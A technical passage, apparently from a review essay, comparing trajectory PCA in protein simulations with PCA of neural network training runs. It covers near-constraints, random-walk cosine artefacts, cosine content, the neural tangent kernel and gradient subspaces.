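Mao and colleagues also treated speed as irrelevant. Two networks may follow the same path at different rates, and comparing them step by step would make them look different. The researchers therefore gave each checkpoint a progress value between 0 and 1, based on the nearest point on the shortest path from equal probabilities for every class to the correct labels, and compared networks at equal progress. By this measure, the paths differed most by architecture and next most by training algorithm, while details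 such as the learning rate mattered little. A larger residual network (a common design for images) followed a path similar to that of a smaller one but made more progress per update.

Nearly all the paths start close to equal probabilities, and the successful ones end close to the correct labels, which probably explains part of their similarity, but not all of it. The networks followed similar routes that differed from the shortest path. Some networks started elsewhere because they had first learned random labels, but their paths soon merged with the others. On the test images, where the networks ended in different places, three components still captured most of the stress.

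*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the small number of dimensions to the task. It argues that a lack of flexibility cannot be the reason, because the networks were flexible enough to fit all the training data. The paper supports this explanation with an analysis of linear networks, which train along similar paths and are simple enough to study mathematically. If this explanation is right, the result depends at least as much on CIFAR-10 as on neural networks, and a more varied task might spread the same networks over many more dimensions.

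### Inputs in place of atoms

Choosing inputs for a network corresponds to choosing atoms for a protein, and it also determines how much each input counts in the distance. Repeating an input multiplies its contribution, as a larger mass does for an atom in mass-weighted PCA.

The model that learned its data in two halves shows how much this can matter. With one input for each half, the first component explained 75% of the variance and depended equally on both halves. With nine copies of the first input, it explained 93%, and 97% of its squared length belonged to the first half, even though the model had learned exactly the same things in the same order. Ordinary text contains many near-copies, such as common phrases and standard notices, so a researcher can easily introduce weights like these by accident.

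The number of inputs seems to matter less than their variety. Carroll and colleagues describe their results as insensitive to the number of sequences once there are at least 16, although the results for 16 and 512 sequences matched only roughly. Mao and colleagues recomputed their components from 50 images, and even from 10, and the components still preserved the distances between the original models well.

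Such small samples can work because the distance between two checkpoints is a sum or average over the inputs, and a random sample gives a fair estimate of an average if most inputs behave alike. But small samples usually miss rare behaviour. If a network's answers change on only one input in 1,000, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one of those inputs. A sample of 10,000 would include about ten, but they would supply only a thousandth of the columns, so the change would have to be very large to appear in a leading component.

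A researcher interested in a rare behaviour therefore has to choose inputs that elicit it. For example, Olsson and colleagues used repeated random tokens to detect induction heads, although they ran their PCA on ordinary text. Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers could also run trajectory PCA on inputs unlike the training data. David and Jacobs similarly advise studying small motions in proteins by running PCA on just the region where they occur.

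## Separating large motions from small ones

PCA ranks components by variance, but the analyst must decide where the large ones end. Calling the rest near-constraints is a stronger claim, because it implies that something holds the system in place along those directions. Amadei and colleagues supported the idea with two proofs in the appendices to their 1993 paper. Appendix A uses only geometry, while Appendix B, their argument for simulating the large motions alone, depends on the physics of a molecule at constant temperature.

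### From a constraint to a small eigenvalue

Appendix A starts from a rule that the coordinates always nearly obey, written as a function G that stays within a small distance ε of zero:

|G(x)| ≤ ε

For two bonded atoms, G could be the distance between them minus the normal length of the bond. The proof has three steps:

1. Near the average position x̄, replace G with its straight-line approximation G(x̄) + g·(x − x̄), where g is the gradient of G at x̄.
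2. G(x) and G(x̄) both lie within ε of zero, so they differ by at most 2ε. This means that |g·(x − x̄)| ≤ 2ε.
3. Multiply the covariance matrix by g. The result, Cg, is the average of (x − x̄) times g·(x − x̄). The second factor never exceeds 2ε, so Cg shrinks to zero as ε does.

The gradient g is therefore nearly an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue close to zero, and P independent rules produce P such eigenvalues. If g has length one and the rule holds to within ε, the variance along g is at most 4ε². For example, when ε is 0.01, the variance is at most 0.0004.

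The proof requires the rule to be close to linear over the whole range of the motion. For example, an atom moving on a circle of radius 1 has coordinates that obey x² + y² = 1 exactly. If it travels all the way round at a steady speed, each coordinate has a variance of 0.5 and PCA finds no direction of low variance. If it covers only 0.1 radians on either side of one point, the variance along the radius is about 1,500 times smaller than the variance along the arc, so PCA clearly reveals the constraint.

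The argument in Appendix A uses no masses, forces or temperature, so it also holds for network outputs. If a researcher records the probabilities of all ten classes for each image, each set of ten adds up to one, so PCA returns at least one zero eigenvalue per image. These zero eigenvalues follow from the definition of probability and give no information about training.

### Small eigenvalues without a constraint

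In practice researchers reason in the other direction, inferring a constraint from a small eigenvalue, which Appendix A does not support. One reason is that T checkpoints give at most T − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, because the centred rows add up to zero.

The lysozyme simulation in water avoided this limit because it had 18,000 frames for 3,792 coordinates. The regression network of Hoogland and colleagues had only 5,000 checkpoints for 81,920 outputs, so at least 76,921 (94%) of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues must be zero, regardless of how the network behaves.

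Saving more checkpoints removes this limit, but a direction with little motion can still have several explanations. In a warm protein, collisions constantly push the atoms in every direction, so a direction with little motion must be stiff. In training, an output can also stay still because the loss has no gradient with respect to it, or because it changes too slowly to detect within the run. A second run with a different random seed can partly distinguish these cases. A constraint built into the outputs will hold in both runs, whereas a direction that showed no variation only because there were too few checkpoints may well vary in the second.

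### Freezing the small coordinates

Appendix B divides the coordinates into large ones, ξ, and small ones, s, and argues that one can hold the small ones at zero:

1. At equilibrium, the probability of a shape with energy V is proportional to exp(−V/k_BT). This is the Boltzmann distribution.
2. Suppose the simulation shows that each small coordinate s_i has a narrow Gaussian distribution around zero, with variance λ_i, independent of the other coordinates. By the Boltzmann formula, the energy must then be approximately V(ξ, 0) + ½ Σ (k_BT/λ_i) s_i². Each small coordinate behaves like a spring of stiffness k_BT/λ_i.
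3. As the variances shrink to zero, the springs become infinitely stiff and the small coordinates stay at zero.
4. The atoms' different masses still link the two groups, so the authors tilt the axes of the small coordinates until the mass terms separate. The large coordinates then have their own equations of motion, with forces that depend only on V(ξ, 0).

The second step assumes more than the lysozyme data showed. If ξ is Gaussian and s is either 0.1ξ or −0.1ξ, with equal probability regardless of ξ, then s is narrow and Gaussian and has zero covariance with ξ, yet ξ determines the magnitude of s exactly. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that such dependence is possible.

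The stiffness of the springs may also change as the large coordinates move. Suppose there is a single small coordinate, with energy V = c(ξ) + ½a(ξ)s². Averaging over s at temperature T gives an effective energy for ξ, called a free energy:

F(ξ) = c(ξ) + ½ k_BT ln a(ξ) + constant

Fixing s at zero leaves only c(ξ). The omitted term matters even when the springs are very stiff, because it depends on the ratio of their stiffness at one value of ξ to their stiffness at another. Many small motions can therefore strongly affect a large one, even if each has a negligible effect alone. If 3,000 small coordinates each become 1% stiffer as a protein closes, the omitted terms add up to about 15 k_BT, which makes the closed shape about three million times less likely.

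### What happened in proteins

A year after the lysozyme paper, *Harmonic and anharmonic aspects in the dynamics of BPTI* (Hayward, Kitao and Gō, 1994) compared a 200-picosecond vacuum simulation of trypsin inhibitor with a normal mode analysis. The protein appeared to cross energy barriers along the first component. The higher components had nearly Gaussian distributions, as Appendix B requires. With the first component removed, the two methods agreed well, except that the variances in the simulation were on average about twice those from the normal mode analysis.

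In step 2 of Appendix B, doubling the variance halves the stiffness. In *Harmonicity and anharmonicity in protein dynamics* (1995), the same researchers proposed that the free energy over a large subspace has the same parabolic shape as at a single minimum, but wider. A protein moving among many small energy minima can produce this shape, so a Gaussian distribution does not prove that a coordinate is confined to a single harmonic minimum. The researchers also found that anharmonic components made up 12% of the total and accounted for 98% of the fluctuation. The essential subspace in the lysozyme paper was much smaller, with less than 1% of the dimensions, but the two papers defined these groups differently. Hayward (2023) reports in *A Retrospective on the Development of Methods* that lysozyme in water gave a comparable result.

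Couplings like these caused trouble for attempts to simulate the large coordinates alone. Essential dynamics sampling avoids the problem because it steers a full simulation, in which the small coordinates remain free to adjust. In 1996 Amadei and colleagues applied it to HPr, a protein that carries phosphate groups. The resulting structures passed many geometrical checks, which suggests the steering had not pushed the protein into impossible shapes. Movement within the essential subspace resembled diffusion. The equations in Appendix B contain no friction or random kicks, but in a real protein the small coordinates and the surrounding water presumably supply both.

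A more modest kind of reduction has worked. At equilibrium, the covariance matrix predicts how a protein shifts under a weak force f:

shift = C f / k_BT

Each component responds in proportion to its variance, so omitting those with small variances changes the result little. Hayward describes using this formula to simulate maltose, a sugar, entering a protein that binds it. With only 26 of the 17,205 components, the two halves of the protein moved much as they do between the crystal structures with and without maltose. Components with small variances are unimportant here because the formula ties a component's variance to its softness.

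### Large motions and slow motions

Freezing a coordinate also assumes that it settles quickly, before the coordinates with large motions have moved much. Hayward and de Groot say that the largest motions are usually also the slowest. A simple model of a spring in a thick fluid explains why. If the spring has stiffness k, the variance of its position is k_BT/k and its settling time is the friction coefficient divided by k. If the friction is the same everywhere, softer springs move further and take longer to settle.

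Energy barriers break this link. A side chain may wait a long time before flipping, then move only a short distance. Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA) looks for slow motions directly. It uses a second covariance matrix, C(τ), which pairs each coordinate with the value of every coordinate a time τ later, and solves

C(τ)v = ρ C(0)v

In this equation, C(0) is the ordinary covariance matrix, and ρ is the correlation between a score now and the same score a time τ later. Suppose two independent coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, and their correlations with their own values a nanosecond later are 0.1 and 0.9. PCA ranks the first coordinate higher, with 90% of the variance, while TICA ranks the second higher. If the second coordinate describes a flip that opens a binding site, a researcher who keeps only the leading principal component will miss the flip.

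TICA is harder to apply to a training run because it was designed for systems that fluctuate around a fixed average. Any score that drifts steadily through training has a lagged correlation near one, whether or not it reflects a separate slow process.

### Training and the missing equilibrium

A training run goes from random weights to low loss and does not return. The distribution of its scores depends on how fast the network moved and when the researcher saved checkpoints. For example, a score that rises at a steady rate from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12 whatever the shape of the loss, so calculating a stiffness from this variance, as in Appendix B, would be meaningless.

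The late part of training is a better candidate for equilibrium. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, picture the loss as a river valley, with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The weights bounce quickly between the sides while drifting slowly along the river. With a constant learning rate η, a weight in a direction of curvature a settles into a Gaussian distribution, with

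variance ≈ ησ²/(2a)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the gradient. This has the same form as a protein's k_BT/k, with the learning rate playing the part of temperature. The average extra loss per direction is ησ²/4, which does not depend on the curvature.

To test the model, the researchers trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, and varied the learning rate at the end of training. The final loss rose linearly with this rate, as predicted, except at very low rates. From the slope, they estimated that about 5 million directions, or 4%, were steep. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) uses the same landscape and finds that the steep directions contribute a free energy that affects the slow drift. If the valley narrows downstream, this contribution pushes the weights back upstream. Freezing the steep directions would omit this contribution,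 as freezing does in a protein.

The GPT-2 test measured the total loss, not the variance in each direction. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) measured that variance by running PCA on 2,500 weights of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They covered ten passes through the data late in training, when the loss was changing slowly. The first component drifted steadily. Moving along it mainly widened the gap between the outputs for the right and wrong classes, so this drift resembles the growth in confidence that can dominate PCA on logits. The other components moved like random walks.

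Among these other components, the variance was largest where the loss was steepest. In a physical system at equilibrium, doubling the width of a valley quadruples the variance, but Feng and Tu found that it reduced the variance to roughly one sixteenth. They attribute this to noise that depends on direction. Each small batch of data has its own valley, with the lowest point in a slightly different place. These low points are more spread out along flat directions, but the pull towards them is so much stronger along steep directions that the gradient noise is greatest there. Their theory reproduces the reversal, but predicts a reduction to one quarter.

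In the formula of Liu and colleagues, the relation between curvature and variance depends on the noise. If σ² is the same in all directions, steep directions vary least. If it is proportional to the curvature, all directions vary equally, and if it rises faster than the curvature, steep directions vary most. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives the reversed relation, with larger variance in steeper directions, for a two-layer linear network. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reviews theories that predict nearly equal variances in most directions. The question remains open, but a small variance in the weights, even late in training, is not reliable evidence of a stiff direction.

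### How outputs move during training

Trajectory PCA usually describes outputs, so Appendix B would need an equation of motion for outputs. One can derive it from gradient descent. Let f be the list of recorded outputs and w the list of weights. Let J be the table of slopes that shows how much each recorded output changes with each weight, and J_train the same table for the outputs on the training data. With very small steps, training approximates a smooth flow:

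dw/dt = −J_trainᵀ g

where g lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the training outputs. Multiplying by J gives the change in the recorded outputs:

df/dt = −K g, with K = J J_trainᵀ

The matrix K is called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry measures how much a weight change that raises one training output also raises one recorded output.

K depends on all the weights, so even a complete list of outputs, let alone a few components, does not determine how the network will change next. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, and the single output f = uv has the kernel u² + v². With u = v = 1, the output is 1 and the kernel is 2. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the output is still 1, but the kernel is about 100, so the same error would shrink about 50 times as fast.

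In this tiny network, however, training leaves u² − v² unchanged. Anyone who knows its starting value can calculate the kernel from the output, since K = √((u² − v²)² + 4f²), and the output then has an equation of its own. For a few output components of a larger network to evolve by themselves, the following conditions would be enough:

- The recorded outputs are the training outputs, or at least determine g.
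- The kernel stays constant, or depends only on those components.
- The kernel turns any combination of those components into another combination of the same components.
- The slopes of the loss along those components do not depend on the others.

Suppose a network with two training outputs is trained with a squared-error loss, and its kernel is constant, with 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two. The error in the sum of the outputs then shrinks as e^(−3t) and the error in their difference as e^(−t), and neither affects the other. With the usual loss for language models, the slopes depend on probabilities, and each probability depends on all the logits at its position, so the last condition can fail even when the kernel is constant.

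A constant kernel is a good approximation in the lazy regime, where networks are extremely wide and their weights barely change during training. Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, use this approximation to explain why training might need few dimensions, but call these conditions "too theoretically ideal". With a constant kernel and squared error, each independent part of the error shrinks fastest at the start, so a sudden improvement much later, like the one that accompanies induction heads, probably requires the kernel to change.

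The constant-kernel case also shows that a component with small variance may be moving slowly rather than constrained. Suppose a third component of the error shrinks as e^(−0.01t). By time 10, the first two have almost reached their targets, while the third has covered less than 10% of the distance. PCA on the trajectory up to then would rank the third component low, and an analyst might call it a near-constraint, but by time 300 it would have covered 95% of the distance.

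### Training inside a few directions

Experiments on network weights are closer to the reduced simulation that Amadei and colleagues proposed. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier with 78,330 weights, saved the weights after each of 30 passes through the data, and ran PCA on them. The first five components accounted for over 90% of the variance. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights, allowing the weights to move only along the first 15 components. The restricted network classified 85.2% of test images correctly, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. Earlier attempts with 7,982 randomly chosen directions had reached 58% and 70%.

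Freezing the small components worked here, although the researchers needed an ordinary training run to find the 15 directions. Training restricted to those directions soon did better than the network had done when they stopped saving weights, so it was not just recovering a solution already found.

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) chose directions differently and found the opposite. It used the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction. After a short period of training, the gradient lay mostly along the few directions where the loss curved most sharply, about as many as there were classes. This seemed to imply that learning happens along those directions.

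Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the idea on three small networks, including a transformer. Their "dominant subspace" is defined by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so it is not an essential subspace found by PCA. They trained each network normally until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the dominant subspace, then continued with only part of each update. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the dominant part. When they kept only the small remainder, which they call the bulk, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training. The image network was only about 53% accurate when the updates were changed, so the effect is not confined to the end of training.

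Noise explains most of the gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace. Each noisy update moves the network slightly up the side of a valley in the loss, and the next gradient step mostly moves it back down. When the researchers used all the training data for every step, the gradient quickly left the dominant subspace, and it returned when they went back to small batches. They illustrate such a valley with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the steep x direction makes up 99.9% of the gradient's length, but moving along it could remove only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175.

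Later studies have found the same division. In *BSFA* (2025), training speed depended strongly on the size of the bulk updates but hardly at all on the size of the dominant ones. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several computers train copies of a network and periodically combine their updates. The steep directions still matter for stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training from the start with only bulk updates often diverged at high learning rates. Steep directions can also be useful for learning. In *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) proved that the path of training lines up with them for two simple classification tasks.

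The results of Li and of Song are compatible, because over a long run, small steps that add up can produce more variance than large steps that cancel out. Suppose one weight jumps back and forth between +1 and −1 while another rises by 0.01 per step. Over 10,000 steps, the jumping weight has a variance of 1 and the rising weight about 833, so PCA picks out the steady rise. Over 100 steps, the rising weight has a variance of about 0.08, so PCA picks out the jumping. Whether a direction counts as a large motion can therefore depend on the length of the window.

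*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) did find a set of directions that were of little use for learning. The paper examines how a small change in the starting weights affects the final ones. In many directions, which it also calls the bulk, training leaves the change almost unaltered. Restricting training to these directions prevented learning unless there were about 4,000 of them, whereas about 300 directions in which training shrinks such changes were enough.

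### When small variance means unimportant

An analyst who only wants to describe where a run went can safely ignore components with small variance. Rebuilding the outputs from the leading components gives a mean squared error equal to the sum of the omitted eigenvalues, so the analyst knows how much the summary leaves out.

Leaving out low-variance components can be a serious omission if the aim is to explain performance. Suppose a network's predictions have a total variance of 1 over a run and its final squared error, summed over the same outputs, is 0.001. Omitting components that together account for 1% of the variance adds 0.01 to the reconstruction error on average, which is ten times the network's final error. Late improvements often account for little of the variance, because most of the movement happens early.

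To check whether the smaller components affect performance, a researcher can rebuild each checkpoint's outputs from the mean and the leading components, then compare the loss of the rebuilt outputs with the real loss. This requires no retraining. If the two losses agree, the omitted components made little difference to performance at that checkpoint. The comparison needs every output that enters the loss, so a single logit per position would not be enough.

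Neither calculation can show that a small component is unimportant for learning. In a protein at equilibrium, small variance is evidence of stiffness, but even there the small motions changed the forces on the large ones. In a training run, small variance is not evidence of stiffness, so showing that a component is unimportant requires an experiment that blocks or alters movement along it, as Song and colleagues did with weights.

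## How random diffusion imitates collective motion

PCA can return a few large components and many small ones even when nothing guides the motion. Berk Hess proved this for a random walk in 2000. Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile (2024) explain in *Fortuitous Correlations in Molecular Dynamics Simulations* that each score of a random walk follows a cosine curve if no force holds the system back. Hess cited several published protein simulations whose scores had this shape and added examples of his own. He suggested that these simulations were too short for the confining forces to affect the proteins' motion. The cosines disappeared in proteins that had stayed in one energy well for a relatively long time.

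In a message to other GROMACS users, Hess (2004), in *ED analysis*, wrote out the first two scores for a run of length T:

p₁(t) = A cos(πt/T)

p₂(t) = (A/2) cos(2πt/T)

Over the run, the first principal component score follows half a period of a cosine, moving from one extreme to the other. The second score falls until the middle of the run and then rises again. Plotted against each other, the two scores form an arch, which a researcher could easily mistake for a protein moving from one shape through an intermediate and settling into another.

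Diffusion can also imitate separate energy valleys. A cosine changes slowly near its extremes, so its distance from the centre is above 90% of its amplitude 29% of the time and below 10% only 6% of the time, although both regions have the same total width. A histogram of a cosine-shaped score therefore has two peaks. This weakens the case for treating the non-Gaussian distributions in the 1993 lysozyme study as evidence of energy valleys.

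### Why a random walk produces cosines

The random walk here takes T steps of length one, each in a random direction, through a space with many dimensions. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived the walk's principal components with matrix algebra. A shorter derivation starts from G, the table of inner products between the walk's states. The eigenvectors of G give the score curves.

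1. In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles. In 10,000 dimensions, the inner product of two random steps is typically about 0.01, against 1 for a step with itself.
2. The position after t steps is the sum of those steps. The positions after 300 and 500 steps share 300 steps, so their inner product is about 300. In general it is min(s, t), the smaller of the two step numbers.
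3. Let u(t) be a score curve and μ its eigenvalue. Centring makes u average zero and adds a constant to the eigenvector equation. With time treated as continuous, ∫₀ᵀ min(s, t) u(s) ds = μu(t) + constant.
4. Differentiating once gives ∫ₜᵀ u(s) ds = μu′(t). The left side is zero at t = T, where nothing remains to add up, and at t = 0, because u averages zero. The score curve is therefore flat at both ends.
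5. Differentiating again gives −u(t) = μu″(t), which only sines and cosines satisfy. The ones that are flat at both ends are

u_k(t) = cos(kπt/T), with μ_k = T²/(π²k²)

The values of 1/k² add up to π²/6, so component k explains a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components explain 60.8%, 15.2% and 6.8%. An analyst who saw these shares in a protein simulation could well conclude that the protein had a small essential subspace.

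Nothing in the walk favours these directions, so a second walk would produce the same curves and percentages, but with components pointing in different directions. The steps can come from any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile note that statisticians have long known a simpler version of the effect. In 1926 Yule used shuffled playing cards to show that two independent quantities that change over time often appear correlated, and he called these "nonsense" correlations.

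The arch follows from the identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Substituting the two scores gives

p₂ = p₁²/A − A/2

This is a parabola whose turning point comes halfway through the recording. The third score turns one third and two thirds of the way through. These times depend only on when the recording starts and stops.

### Measuring the resemblance

Protein researchers use cosine content to check for this pattern. The GROMACS manual defines it for component i as

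cosine content = (2/T) × (∫ cos(iπt/T) p_i(t) dt)² / ∫ p_i(t)² dt

with both integrals running from 0 to T. The value is 1 if the score is exactly the cosine expected for that component, and 0 if it has no overlap with that cosine. According to the manual, values close to 1 for the first few components mean that random diffusion, rather than the shape of the energy landscape, produced the largest fluctuations.

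Intermediate values of cosine content are harder to interpret. *Dynamozones are the most obvious sign of the evolution of conformational dynamics in HIV-1 protease* treats values near 0.2, and sometimes up to 0.5, as acceptable. *Can molecular dynamics simulations help in discriminating correct from erroneous protein 3D models?* reports a maximum of 0.65 and concludes that some of its simulations may have been a little short, but that the value is difficult to interpret with certainty. Researchers can also calculate cosine content for several lengths of the same simulation, as *Structural Implications of Missense Point Mutations in Shwachman–Bodian–Diamond Syndrome Protein (SBDS)* does.

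A low cosine content does not guarantee that the components are real. Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile simulated 100 independent coordinates, each held by an identical spring. The coordinates needed about 250 steps to reach their equilibrium spread, and each run lasted 1,000 steps, long enough for the springs to limit the spread. All directions were equivalent by construction, yet PCA on a single run found a few directions with large fluctuations and many that looked nearly constrained. The distributions of the leading scores also had structure that the springs could not have produced.

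They found similar behaviour in human serum albumin and human lysozyme, using 100 simulations of 10 nanoseconds for each protein. Combining simulations into one dataset reduced the errors and, with enough simulations, removed them, because accidental correlations differ from run to run while those caused by the molecule's structure recur.

Cosine content has a more basic weakness for training runs, because a high value for the first component cannot distinguish progress from diffusion. A score that rises at a constant rate throughout training, with no randomness, has a cosine content of 96/π⁴, or 0.986, because a straight line closely resembles half a period of a cosine. A high value is a useful warning for a protein in equilibrium, which should not drift steadily, but a network is supposed to make progress.

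### Random walks in the weights

*Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA* (Lorch, 2016) reported the pattern in neural networks before anyone had explained it there. Lorch analysed the weights of small image classifiers, using 1,000 or 2,000 snapshots per run. Whenever training succeeded, the score on the first principal component rose throughout, while the score on the second rose and then fell, "usually around the halfway point". This happened with two datasets and various training algorithms and settings.

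Some pairs of later components traced Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by two coordinates that oscillate at different frequencies. Lorch suggested that the weights might be behaving like a system of coupled springs. The random-walk result offers a simpler explanation for both patterns and for why they changed so little between experiments.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein gave that explanation in 2018, apparently without knowing of Hess's work. They simulated 1,000 steps of a random walk in 10,000 dimensions, and the scores differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. They then changed the walk in two ways to make it more like training.

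One variant added momentum, a common training technique in which each update carries over part of the previous one. In a very long walk this leaves the variance shares unchanged, while in a shorter one it moves variance towards the leading components. The other variant added a restoring force:

x_t = (1 − α)x_(t−1) + random step

At each step the force pulls the walk back by a fraction α of its distance from the origin. In a space of very many dimensions, the walk moves outwards until it is about 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the origin, then wanders around a sphere of that radius without returning to the origin. With α = 0.01, the radius is about seven step lengths, and the pull starts to matter after roughly 50 steps.

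Over 1,000 steps, a force of α = 0.0001 made almost no visible difference to the PCA plots, while a force of 0.1 made the cosines unrecognisable. If the force varies with direction, the directions where it is weak eventually dominate the leading components, and motion along them still looks like a free random walk. A loss with even a small proportion of nearly flat directions could therefore produce cosines.

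Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this theory with the actual training of two image classifiers. They trained a linear model on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They reduced ResNet-50's weights to 30,000 random combinations to make PCA feasible. For each model, they analysed the first, middle and last 1,500 steps separately, as well as snapshots from the whole run.

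In the middle 1,500 steps, ResNet-50's path looked almost identical to a random walk. The main difference was extra variance on the first component, which bent the ends of the parabola slightly outwards. The researchers took this as a sign of drift, a steady movement in one direction in addition to the random steps. By the middle of training, the linear model looked more like a random walk with a restoring force.

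The bend remains when the random walk has drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long walk the first component aligns with the drift. Its score is then nearly a straight line, and the second score must be uncorrelated with it. Solving the eigenvector equation under that condition gives a full cosine for the second score, which again turns at the midpoint. A network can therefore make steady progress in one direction, wander randomly in others and still produce an arch without entering a new stage of training.

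*The purposeful drunkard* sensibly calls the random walk the "null hypothesis" for any ordered data with memory. It also says that seeing a random walk means the updates are random and the system is not learning. If "seeing" means looking at a PCA plot, ResNet-50 is a counterexample, because its plot looks like a random walk's but it reached 71% accuracy on images held back from training. Learning may need only a small, consistent part of each update, while the leading components mostly reflect the rest.

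### Oscillations without randomness

The pattern also appears without randomness. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA finds oscillating components in data that merely change smoothly, or that contain the same brief signal shifted in time. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that smooth signals consist mostly of slow variation. A method that maximizes variance therefore tends to return slow waves, much as a filter that removes high frequencies would. They warn that any result from such methods is "compatible with a large family of potential realities".

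If the similarity between two states, as measured by their inner product, depends mainly on the time between them, the eigenvectors of G are approximately waves, whatever caused the similarity. Training meets at least part of this condition because neighbouring checkpoints nearly always resemble each other more than distant ones.

Time shifts produce a second component in a different way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers brain cells that all respond with the same signal z(t), each at a slightly different time. For cell i, with strength a_i and a small shift τ_i, the response is approximately

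a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

PCA therefore tends to find one component shaped like the signal and another shaped like its rate of change.

The same algebra applies to a network's outputs. Suppose a network learns every input along the same S-shaped curve, but learns some slightly earlier than others. The rate of change of an S-curve rises and then falls, so the score on the second component does too, peaking where learning is fastest. This component separates inputs learned early from those learned late. The peak does not mark a boundary between two kinds of learning, because every input went through the same process.

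### The pattern in network outputs

The 2018 experiments used weights, whereas the transformer studies used losses, logits or predictions. The derivation still applies while each weight's effect on the outputs stays roughly constant, because independent random changes in the weights then cause independent random changes in the outputs. But outputs on similar inputs move together, so 10,000 recorded numbers may have far fewer than 10,000 effective dimensions. The cosines should then be less clean than in a simulation with 10,000 independent coordinates.

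Hoogland and colleagues report how much variance their first three components explained, and plot their score curves beside those of a simulated random walk. They did not compare the percentages, so the comparison in this table is not theirs:

| Path | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression network | 65% | 8% | 5% |
| Random walk with equal steps | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% |
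| Random walk with steps that shrink to a tenth | 62.8% | 14.7% | 6.4% |
| Steady learning in two stages | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The row for shrinking steps comes from the same eigenvector equation, with step lengths that fall exponentially during the run. The last row describes the model that learns one half of its data and then the other, now with many evenly spaced checkpoints and the same steady pace in both halves.

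The language model's percentages are very close to those of a random walk, but that alone does not prove diffusion. Many processes produce one large component followed by smaller ones, and shuffling the checkpoints would destroy any resemblance to a walk without changing the percentages. The regression network's second component is only about half as large as a walk's, but this does not rule out diffusion, since drift also changes the shares. The comparison does show that a first component with 56% or 65% of the variance is not, by itself, evidence of an essential subspace.

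Hoogland and colleagues rightly say that Lissajous curves should be understood as "the null hypothesis" for a training run, and that a turning point alone is not enough evidence of an important event. However, a null hypothesis is only useful with a test that could reject it, and they made their comparison with a random walk by eye.

They add that one can also be too cautious. In their models, many leading scores resembled cosines only during certain stages. A few such stages could dominate the plots and the explained variance, even if the rest of the run contained real structure.

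Score curves that resemble cosines for only part of the run are evidence against a random walk with equal steps, but not against one whose step size changes. In the shrinking-step example, the second score reaches its turning point 26% of the way through the run instead of halfway, and the curves change slowly near the end, so they look like cosines compressed at the start and stretched at the end. Learning rates often fall during training, and networks usually change fastest at the start, so the scores of a random path could easily depart from regular cosines when plotted against training steps.

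Their other safeguard is the rule that a form, the point that a path seems to circle, must appear in all three planes at once. Hoogland and colleagues introduced this rule to guard against artefacts of smoothing, not diffusion, but it has some force against both. A random walk bends around its midpoint in the plane of components 1 and 2. Its squared distance there from the average of the whole run is

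A²/4 + A² sin⁴(π(t/T − ½))

From 40% to 60% of the way through the run, this distance stays within 4% of its minimum, so the walk appears to circle its own average. It also bends around that point in the plane of components 2 and 3, but in the plane of components 1 and 3 it passes straight through without stopping. The midpoint of an ideal walk therefore fails the rule.

The positions of the language model's forms are further evidence against that explanation. A random walk circles its average, which scores zero on every component, but both forms lie far from zero.

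A strict form is also much rarer than the rule suggests. If the circle's centres agree exactly in all three planes, the paper's equations imply that all three scores must stop changing at the same step. Hoogland and colleagues checked a weaker condition, that each score either has a turning point near that step or roughly equals the form's coordinate. At step 17,700, for example, the language model's first score was −31 and the form's coordinate was −21. But a score that is still changing as it passes through the form's coordinate fails the paper's next condition.

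The forms they found are therefore approximate, so it is important to know how often a random path would come equally close. As further evidence, Hoogland and colleagues plotted the distance from the network to each form without smoothing and found flat minima. These plots make smoothing an unlikely cause, but the formula above shows that flat minima also occur in a pure random walk.

### Telling a stage from diffusion

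A real change of stage can produce the same bend as a random walk. In the two-stage run, the first score is a straight line and the second is a triangle with its corner at the switch. Both scores have a cosine content of 0.986. The path has a sharp corner instead of the smooth arch of a random walk, but smoothing would round the corner.

Researchers therefore cannot use a high cosine content to rule out a stage, or a low one to rule out a random walk with uneven steps. Cosine content is still worth reporting because other researchers can reproduce it, unlike a judgement by eye. Two further tests could better distinguish a stage from a random walk.

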